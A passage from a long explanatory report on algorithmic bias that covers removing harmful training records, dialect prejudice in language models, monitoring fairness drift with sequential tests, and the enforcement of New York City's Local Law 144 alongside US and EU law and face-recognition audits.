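4. Delete every record with a negative average and train the model again.

If τ is a record's effect on a group, its score is

score = Σ (e^ℓ × τ) / Σ e^ℓ

with both sums running over the groups. Suppose the errors of two groups are 0.2 and 1.0, which gives them weights of 0.31 and 0.69. A record that helps the first group by 0.02 and harms the second by 0.03 scores −0.0145, so the developer deletes it.

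In one test, a model classified celebrities in photographs as young or old. The training data had 40,000 pictures of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so the model could use gender as a shortcut for predicting age.

| Method | Pictures removed | Group labels needed for | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | Nothing | 56.7% |
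| Discard pictures until groups are equal | 30,000 | All the data | 68.5% |
| Sample groups equally, keeping the dataset's size | 0 | All the data | 75.6% |
| Remove harmful examples | About 10,000 | Validation data only | 75.6% |

Removing harmful examples was clearly better than discarding pictures at random, but no better than sampling the groups equally. Its advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know the gender of everyone in the training data. Many of the examples it flagged also had the wrong label. A version that required no group labels did about as well, at 76.0%. However, Zewe notes in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that finding unknown biases would still require some intuition about which groups to look for.

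Deleting records can weaken a shortcut or remove scattered labelling errors, but if the data never showed a disease on dark skin, new records are needed to supply that information. Deletion also depends on correct labels in the validation set. If the hospital algorithm's developers had used costs as the label in that set too, the method would have kept the records that best predicted costs and preserved the bias.

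### Dialect and language models

Language models learn from far more text than any hospital or lender could collect, so they are a good test of whether the quantity of data alone reduces prejudice. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compares what models associated with African Americans when a prompt named their race and when only the dialect of a text suggested it. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the most recent models tested, which chose only positive words, such as "brilliant", when race was explicit, but only negative ones, such as "lazy", when dialect was the only clue.

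OpenAI had trained both models with human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this training hid the models' prejudice, and that developers had no measures against the covert form and seldom tested for it. A hiring test that only changes the names on résumés could also miss covert prejudice.

More recent work suggests that collecting more text will not make up for the shortage of African American Language in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research that found the dialect in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Filters meant to remove low-quality text delete a disproportionate amount of it, so doubling the raw data could leave its share just as small. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in this dialect and often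 gave them lower scores.

To make a model more representative, a developer would therefore have to change the filters and the reward model as well as the text collected. Even then, text that represents the dialect faithfully could include other people's contempt for its speakers. Training the same model with and without additional text in the dialect would show how much of the prejudice comes from the shortage of such text.

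### The case for diversifying anyway

Supporters of diversification can accept most of this evidence and still argue that diverse data are often necessary. In the X-ray experiments, adding data from a second hospital helped in 61 of 108 comparisons. DeepDerm, one of the skin-cancer models described earlier, stopped doing worse on dark skin only after training on new images.

More records can help even when labels are wrong, provided the errors do not all favour the same group. *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which 40% of the women's labels were wrong, with errors in both directions. A training set of 80% women gave a much smaller accuracy gap between women and men than an evenly split one. Random errors tend to cancel out as records accumulate. The errors that Ceccon and colleagues introduced all lowered the same group's outcomes,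 so additional records would repeat them.

Diverse data are also needed to find bias, whatever its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the flaw in the cost label only because they had detailed health records for thousands of Black patients. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues still call inclusion a critical goal in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (2025), a shorter account of their experiments. They would give priority to collecting carefully labelled records from disadvantaged groups for testing models, because without such records a developer could not tell whether adding more people to the training data had helped.

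## Monitoring a system between audits

A tool that passes an audit in January can fail one in June, even if nobody has changed its code. This can happen because of fairness drift, a change after deployment in how a system's results differ between groups.

Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of applicants with steady jobs and 20% of everyone else. If 90% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's have steady jobs, the model approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, as in the earlier examples. Then a large employer near group B's neighbourhoods closes, and only 45% of group B's applicants still have steady jobs. The same model now approves 38% of group B, and the impact ratio falls from 0.79 to 0.68.

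Users and vendors can cause drift too. Recruiters may come to trust a tool and stop looking beyond its top suggestions, or a vendor may change its software's ranking method without telling customers.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied model drift using records of 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. All three models started out more accurate for women than for men, and the gap grew in each. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients.

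Davis and colleagues also ran versions of the models that software recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population became unreliable. Recalibration brought the accuracy gap between the sexes almost back to its original size for readmission, reduced its growth for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia. Without recalibration, the reliability of the pneumonia model's predicted risks had become more similar for men and women, but only because it had got worse for men. Recalibration helped men more and so left a wider gap, which would look like a setback if only the gap were monitored.

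### Barcelona's public employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for local employers. Its analysts turn each employer's requirements into search terms, enter them into a commercial platform called TalentClue, and pick a shortlist from the results. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

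Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates showed larger disparities in some types of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
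| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records before the audit.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving both sexes' rates would alone have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the general decline could account for more than half of the narrowing. The disparity still shrank in relative terms. If there were equal numbers of men and women each year, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87.

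Galdón-Clavell found no record of anyone retraining a model or trying to close the gap. However, TalentClue did not disclose how its software matches and ranks candidates, so an update could have contributed without the agency knowing.

The audit cannot establish what caused any of these disparities. The records omit candidates' qualifications and experience and the analysts' search terms, and 24% of the records lack the candidate's gender. The hiring figures are particularly uncertain because the agency did not systematically track what employers did with the shortlists. Galdón-Clavell, who recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, works for Eticas, an auditing firm that could profit from such monitoring. Even so, an auditor who visited only in 2017 would have reported a much larger disparity than one who visited only in 2022.

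### Frozen values in a moving market

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, provides clearer evidence of drift because the assessor's valuations normally stay fixed for three years while house prices move. The tax on each home depends on its assessed value. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, studied whether the county overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones, using the slope b in

log(assessed value / sale price) = a + b × log(sale price)

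If b is 0, the ratio of assessed value to price does not depend on the price. In Chicago in 2020, b was −0.43. At that slope, a home that sells for half as much as another in the same township has a 35% higher ratio (2^0.43 = 1.35), so its owner pays 35% more tax per dollar of value, before any exemptions.

The county replaced simple regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and more detailed data. It introduced the new system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu estimated the system's effect in Chicago by comparing the change in slope there with the change in regions that did not yet have it, using 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022. The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, which removed about half of the relative overvaluation of cheaper homes. The average valuation error fell from 40% to 28%.

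In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017, and the new system had no detectable effect on it in 2023. Liu attributes this mainly to the housing market. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. If the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and its price then rises to $120,000, the error disappears without any action by the assessor. Such price rises moved the slope from −0.46 to −0.38 while the 2017 valuations were still in force. In 2023, price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods slowed sharply, and the new valuations were too high where prices had been rising fastest.

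The estimate for Chicago comes from comparing only three regions. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03, or 0.08 without adjusting for neighbourhoods' racial make-up. A stricter check, which reassigns the reform among the three regions, cannot give a p-value below one-third. The reform also combined a new model with new data and procedures, so the effect of the algorithm alone is unknown. The evidence of drift in the southern suburbs is more direct, because the slope there changed before the new system arrived.

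Liu suggests starting an audit when prices in different parts of a market diverge, instead of waiting for a fixed date, but has not tested whether this would work better.

### Setting up a monitor

An organisation can set up a monitor in four steps:

1. **Log each decision.** Record the date, the model's version, the score, the cut-off, what the human reviewer did and, later, the outcome. Store applicants' race, sex and age separately, with restricted access. Galdón-Clavell would also have recruiters record their search terms.
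2. **Choose the measures and the interval.** Track each group's rates as well as the gap, at every stage where people can drop out. Check often enough to limit the harm, but not so often that each check has too few cases.
3. **Set the alarm before looking at new results.** Run the proposed rule on past records to see how often it would have raised a false alarm and how quickly it would have caught a disparity of a given size.
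4. **Name the person who must respond.** Give them a deadline and the power to order an investigation, return to an earlier version or suspend the tool.

The right interval between checks depends on the number of cases. If the lender's 1,500 applications arrive evenly over a year, it receives about 19 a week from group A and 10 from group B. The weekly gap in approval rates then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 19 percentage points, which is larger than the real gap of 12. With quarterly checks, the standard error falls to about 5 points.

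Responsibility for monitoring is often split between the provider, which can change the model, and the deployer, which usually has the records of who applied and who was selected. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but providers may need deployers' data to do so. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

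### Repeated checks and false alarms

The simplest monitor repeats an ordinary significance test every week. At the 5% level, a fair system has a 5% chance of failing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, still leads to false alarms. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data accumulate will eventually reject a true hypothesis. A much stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make small, lasting disparities harder to detect.

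A cumulative-sum monitor is better suited to such disparities because it adds up small excesses over time. At each check, it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − allowance)

The allowance is the gap that the organisation will tolerate. Suppose it is 0.05, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 0.10.

| Week | Gap between groups | Gap minus allowance | Running total |
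|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The alarm goes off in week four, although no weekly gap exceeds 0.10. A gap below 0.05 would reduce the total, so a single bad week won't necessarily set off the alarm.

The monitor's results depend heavily on its settings. With the allowance of 0.11 that Narla (2026) used in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, none of these four weeks would have added to the total. Narla tested the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset after adjusting the models to equalize selection rates, then simulated drift by gradually removing 60% of each adjustment's effect. The monitor flagged nine models within two checks because the adjustment had never brought their gap below 0.1. It flagged five more seven or eight checks into the simulated drift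 and never flagged the other seven, although the gap in one of them reached nearly 0.13. Because the drift was simulated, these results don't show how well the monitor would detect real drift.

A cumulative sum does not automatically allow for chance. With 29 applications a week, the size of the lender's weekly gap would average about 15 points, in one direction or the other, even if its model treated both groups alike. A monitor that used the table's settings and ignored the gap's direction would raise the alarm almost immediately.

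### Tests that stay valid at every look

Some sequential tests keep the risk of a false alarm within a fixed limit no matter how often someone checks the results. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) explains the idea with an imaginary sceptic who bets that a system is unfair. If the system is fair, no betting strategy makes money on average, and a sceptic who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A large profit is therefore evidence of unfairness. A monitor who raises an alarm only when the sceptic's wealth reaches 1/α dollars keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below α.

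The lender could pair each applicant from group B with one from group A and keep the pairs in which only one of them got a loan. If the approval rates are equal, the successful applicant is equally likely to come from either group. Suppose the sceptic bets a fifth of their money on group A each time. A win multiplies their wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the applicant from group A is the successful one in 63 of the first 100 such pairs, $1 becomes

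1.2^63 × 0.8^37 = $25

This is above $20, so the alarm goes off. At the lender's actual approval rates, the sceptic would typically need about 220 pairs, including those in which both applicants got the same decision. That is about five months of applications from group B.

This test is slow to detect a disparity that appears after a long fair period. If each group wins 100 of the first 200 bets, the sceptic has less than two cents left and must win back the losses before reaching $20. Restarting the test helps, and *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarts in a monitor that checks credit-risk models every month. But a monitor that restarts indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer has to decide how often false alarms are acceptable.

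*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose confidence intervals are reliable at any single check from monitors whose intervals are reliable at all checks together. A regulator who may act on any week's result needs the second kind.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender can calculate its selection rates immediately, but it may take years to learn who repays. It should group loans by decision date, so that a recent loan doesn't count as a success just because the borrower hasn't had time to default. In the meantime, it could monitor early signs such as missed payments, if staff record them in the same way for each group. It could also look for changes in the mix of applicants, but many of these are harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to tests that respond only to changes that make a model perform worse, which would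 avoid some unnecessary investigations.

A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal results among accepted people do not guarantee equal results overall. An extreme case is the true positive rate, which here is the share of applicants who would repay that the lender approves. If it is calculated only from approved applicants, it is 100% in every group, so the gap between groups is always zero.

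The lender could use a second model to predict which refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the measured disparity. In group B, the lender approved 160 people who would repay and refused 40 who would have repaid. If the second model estimates that 80 of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate appears to be 160/240, or 67%, instead of 80%. If the estimate for group A is correct, the monitor shows a 13-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

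The second model learns only from approved borrowers, who may differ from the people the lender refused. Giving more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants can help, but only if there are enough such borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed a decision system that sometimes accepts people to learn about them. On partly simulated data, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system with access to every outcome.

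Such experiments cost real lenders money. If the lender approved a random 5% of group B's 280 refused applicants, it would make 14 loans. About two borrowers would repay and twelve would default, and the lender would still have very little data.

### Missing group data and small groups

Missing group data leaves a wide range of possible ratios and can also create false drift. If a new application form leads more successful applicants from group B to leave the question about race blank, the group's recorded approval rate will fall even though the lender's decisions have not changed. A monitor should therefore track the share of applicants who don't answer the question and their approval rate.

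Where the law allows it, an organisation can estimate which demographic group people belong to from details such as their name and address. Mistakes in these estimates usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 56% of one group and 44% of another group of the same size, and the estimate is right for 80% of people in each. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured rates are 53.6% and 46.4%, so a 12-point gap appears to be 7.2 points. The lender could correct for this by asking a sample of applicants how they identify. It would have to repeat the survey, because the accuracy of the estimates can change over time.

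Small groups are difficult to monitor even with complete records. Davis and colleagues had data on more than a million patients but could not track racial groups other than Black and white patients from quarter to quarter. In one of Narla's tests, which used the COMPAS data, the largest gap in error rates between groups was 100 percentage points. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap fell to 29.6 points when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people.

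Ferrara would keep small groups in the audit but use a different statistical test for them and define a "no-power zone" where the data are too few to show unfairness. Reporting that a group falls in this zone is better than reporting that it passed. The organisation can then combine several years of data or, if it can query the model, test it on invented cases. Zhou and colleagues' method, which lets an auditor choose each case based on earlier results, sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. The method checks whether the model falls below a set standard for any sizeable group, but it does not estimate the disparity among real applicants.

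### Updates during an audit

If a vendor updates a model during an audit, the results may not describe either version. Opposite disparities in the two versions can cancel out, as they can when an auditor pools data from different jobs.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) considers how to audit selection rates when the owner can keep changing the model. According to Narla, the paper derives how many labelled cases an auditor needs and which updates keep selection rates equal. A simpler precaution is for the deployer to keep a fixed set of past applications and run each new version on them before it goes live. This would reveal changes in the model but not in the applicants, so the deployer still has to monitor real decisions, with separate totals for each version.

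### What current tools do

AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used open-source toolkits, measure disparities at a single point in time. Narla notes that Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates its measures at scheduled intervals and sends an alert when a confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. But it checks each interval separately, so it could miss a small disparity that a cumulative sum would detect.

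FairMon, a free research tool, updates its results as decisions arrive. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe how a user writes a rule, such as a maximum gap between two groups' approval rates, and the tool plots the rates and marks each violation. The user can limit the calculation to a recent period and, when data are scarce, pull a rate towards an expected value. One common formula for this adjustment is

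adjusted rate = (approvals + k × expected rate) / (applications + k)

If the expected rate is 50% and k is 10, three approvals out of three count as 62% instead of 100%. This prevents some false alarms but can delay detection of real discrimination against a small group.

Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on an EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store consistently automated more than 90% of its decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends. A monitor that ran only on Sundays would have missed the weekday difference. Automated decisions are not necessarily worse, so someone would still have to compare their error rates with those of manual decisions.

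Some researchers want software to correct disparities as well as detect them. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of methods for systems in use, calls this enforcement, meaning that the system adjusts its own decisions to keep a fairness measure within a set range. Such a system could act faster than a human reviewer, but it could also meet its target by making outcomes worse for the better-off group without improving them for anyone else. If it changed decisions because of applicants' race or sex, a US employer or lender using it could face a claim of disparate treatment.

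## Legal duties to audit, and how far they are carried out

Few laws require organisations to check for disparities, and even fewer require an outsider to do the checking. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside check, and it has been in force long enough for researchers and state auditors to examine how far employers and the city have carried it out.

### What New York's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to use a tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if it is audited annually. Under the accompanying rules, the auditor cannot have helped build or sell the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but does not need the city's approval. The employer is responsible for the audit, even when a vendor built the tool.

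Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), allows a general notice on the employer's careers page. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one, so an applicant who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

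The law requires no specific action after an audit, as the guidance confirms, because no impact ratio counts as a failure. In one worked example in the rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, but the example does not require the employer to respond. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the department passes discrimination complaints to a different city agency.

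The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer nearly $550,000.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring model. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and a written test and a reference 30% each, so it must have the model audited. The second gives the score 30%, the test 40% and the reference 30%, so it doesn't need an audit, even though the model could put the same people at a disadvantage at both companies.

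### Counting the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents a few months after enforcement began. They searched as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice, including 11 that had published both. Most of the employers were sampled because they hired graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

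The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, or may have decided that the law did not cover the tools they used. Others may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

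The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers had tools that the law covers, which is unknown. The 18 audits would put compliance at 90% if 20 employers had such tools, and at 9% if 200 did. Both figures assume that every employer that published an audit was required to, but one attached a disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York. The law therefore affected how that employer hired, but we can't tell from this whether the replacement process was fairer. The longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

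Published audits may also be more favourable than those that employers keep private. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but the researchers could not establish why.

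Some employers publish poor results: just over half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection included a ratio that low. This is a share of audits, whereas the nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios, so the two figures are closer than they look. But an employer with a low ratio has a reason to hide it, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination, and the damages could far exceed the city's fines.

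### The auditors' account

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of auditing, and blamed industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. In its final rules, the city did widen the part of the definition that describes which statistical techniques count, but it kept the test based on how much weight an employer gives the tool's output.

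Auditors also struggled to get data. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often controls the system, and both may be reluctant to share records with an outsider. Interviewees disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Because the law requires only a report, an auditor who wanted to help a client reduce a disparity had to offer that as a separate service.

The interviews took place in the law's first six months, when people were still learning how it worked. Auditors would gain business from a broader law, and some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented on the draft rules. Still, the auditors' account of clients withholding audits is first-hand, and a search of public websites could not have uncovered this behaviour.

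### How the city enforced the law

The department relied mainly on complaints, which is a poor way to find violations of this law. Its guidance asks complainants to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either, or even that the employer used a tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how Local Law 144 was enforced between July 2023 and June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the Comptroller found only two complaints about automated hiring tools. Some people who tried to complain may not have succeeded, since 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144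 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. One company could account for several of these. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

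The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even a perfect review would have missed the most basic violation, which is using a covered tool without publishing an audit.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because an agency that rarely looks for violations will have little evidence of them, however common they are. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and check whether employers renew their audits each year, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

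The department may since have become more willing to act. It has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October, shortly after giving a speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

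A Council bill from May 2026 would create an office in the department to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI. Local Law 25 of 2026 orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. Neither measure would change which private employers need an audit.

### Federal and state law in the United States

No federal law requires employers to commission a bias audit. The main federal pressure to test a hiring tool came from the risk of a disparate-impact case, and the government has been reducing that risk. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department's later opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, described earlier, also reduces that risk.

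The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, and workers can still sue under them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls these provisions one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying the provisions to AI, and is defending that policy against the current administration.

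In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue a software vendor on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court let the age-discrimination claim proceed provisionally on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software had discriminated.

States have mostly relied on notices and liability rather than requiring audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected attribute. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. The details depend on rules that the state had postponed as of June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

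Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose a tool's purpose, the data it analyses and where those data come from. An earlier version would also have required a statement of the main reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does not require an audit, though a court hearing a claim may consider an employer's efforts to test for bias.

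California's civil rights regulations have applied explicitly to automated hiring systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep records for four years. They do not require bias testing, but the quality of any testing is relevant in a discrimination case.

Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to assess them every year. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments and relies more on notices and on explanations of adverse decisions.

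### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers all three remedies. It classes systems for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, check the data for biases, and monitor the systems after deployment. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

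The EU AI Act lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so it does not require an independent bias audit, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. There is therefore no evidence from practice yet about whether they work better than New York's law.

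### Testing without a legal duty

Hospitals offer some evidence of what organisations do voluntarily. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used their own patients' data to test a model for accuracy, but only 44% had used it to test for bias.

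Together, these figures imply that about 29% of all the hospitals had tested a model for bias locally. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean that they had compared error rates for several groups or made one rough check. It also did not show whether anyone changed a model because of the result.

Organizations test for bias less often than for accuracy, even where the same staff could do both with largely the same records. A law could require bias tests, but New York's experience suggests that the number of tests would depend heavily on who decides which systems the law covers.

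### Change or reassurance

Supporters of New York's approach expected publishing audit results to serve in place of a minimum standard. They thought applicants would avoid employers with poor results, employers would demand fairer tools, and vendors would compete to supply them.

The first step has hardly happened. The students working with Wright and colleagues clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. None of the 13 different reports the researchers collected explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, and someone who needs a job may apply anyway.

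The law can still have an effect if an audit prompts an employer or vendor to act before publishing. A company that sees a ratio of 0.6 may change the tool, and no public document would record it. This is a reasonable argument for auditing, but the company could also avoid publishing the ratio by withholding the report or giving the score less weight, and both are cheaper than repairing the tool.

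Critics therefore want the law to specify what happens after a bad result. Groves and colleagues call for clearer definitions and metrics, and for more accountability. A fixed minimum ratio would be simple to enforce, but it would punish employers for chance results in small groups and give them a stronger reason to claim that their tools are exempt. Requiring an investigation whenever a disparity is large and statistically significant would avoid the first problem. The city could avoid the second by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to declare it, whatever weight the score carries.

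Laws that let employers cite their testing in court may encourage some to test who otherwise would not. But an employer that wants only a defence could commission the least demanding test available. How well these laws work therefore depends largely on whether judges ask what the test could have detected and what the employer did afterwards.

Because of the federal retreat, an employer that publishes a low ratio now has less reason to fear an EEOC investigation, which should make honest reporting less risky. The employer also has less reason to fix the tool.

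## Measuring whether discrimination fell after a remedy

An organisation can audit and retrain a model and still treat people as unequally as before. To show that a remedy worked, a researcher must measure disparity the same way before and after the change. The researcher also needs a similar system that didn't get the remedy for comparison, because disparities can shrink for other reasons, as Barcelona's shortlisting gap apparently did.

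Suppose the lender from the earlier examples retrains its model, and group B's approval rate rises from 44% to 50% while group A's stays at 56%. The gap falls from 12 points to 6. Over the same period, the gap at a similar lender that kept its old model falls from 12 points to 8. The estimated effect of retraining is then

(12 − 6) − (12 − 8) = 2 points

This calculation assumes that, without the retraining, both gaps would have changed by the same amount. The assumption is more plausible if the two gaps changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

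Better scores must also change how people are treated. When researchers changed the label in the hospital algorithm described earlier, they measured the improvement in patients' scores but not any change in the care patients received. Finally, the disparity may have moved to another part of the process. For example, the lender could approve more people from group B but charge them higher interest, or stop advertising in their neighbourhoods so that fewer of them apply.

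### Face recognition

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from three companies that guessed whether a face was male or female. The researchers used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8%, but the rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

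In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test after the first study had named the companies. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
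| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies improved greatly in just over a year. Microsoft's mistakes on photographs of about 270 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to 4.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their software in 2017, so it might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. A company's software could also have improved more on official portraits than on poorly lit snapshots. The study measured the software's errors but did not measure how they affected people.

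It is also hard to tell which of the named companies' changes helped. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had expanded its training data, begun collecting more images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It made these changes together and under public pressure, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

The US standards agency NIST tests a different task, recognising who someone is. A 2019 NIST study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A false positive here is a match between two different people. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

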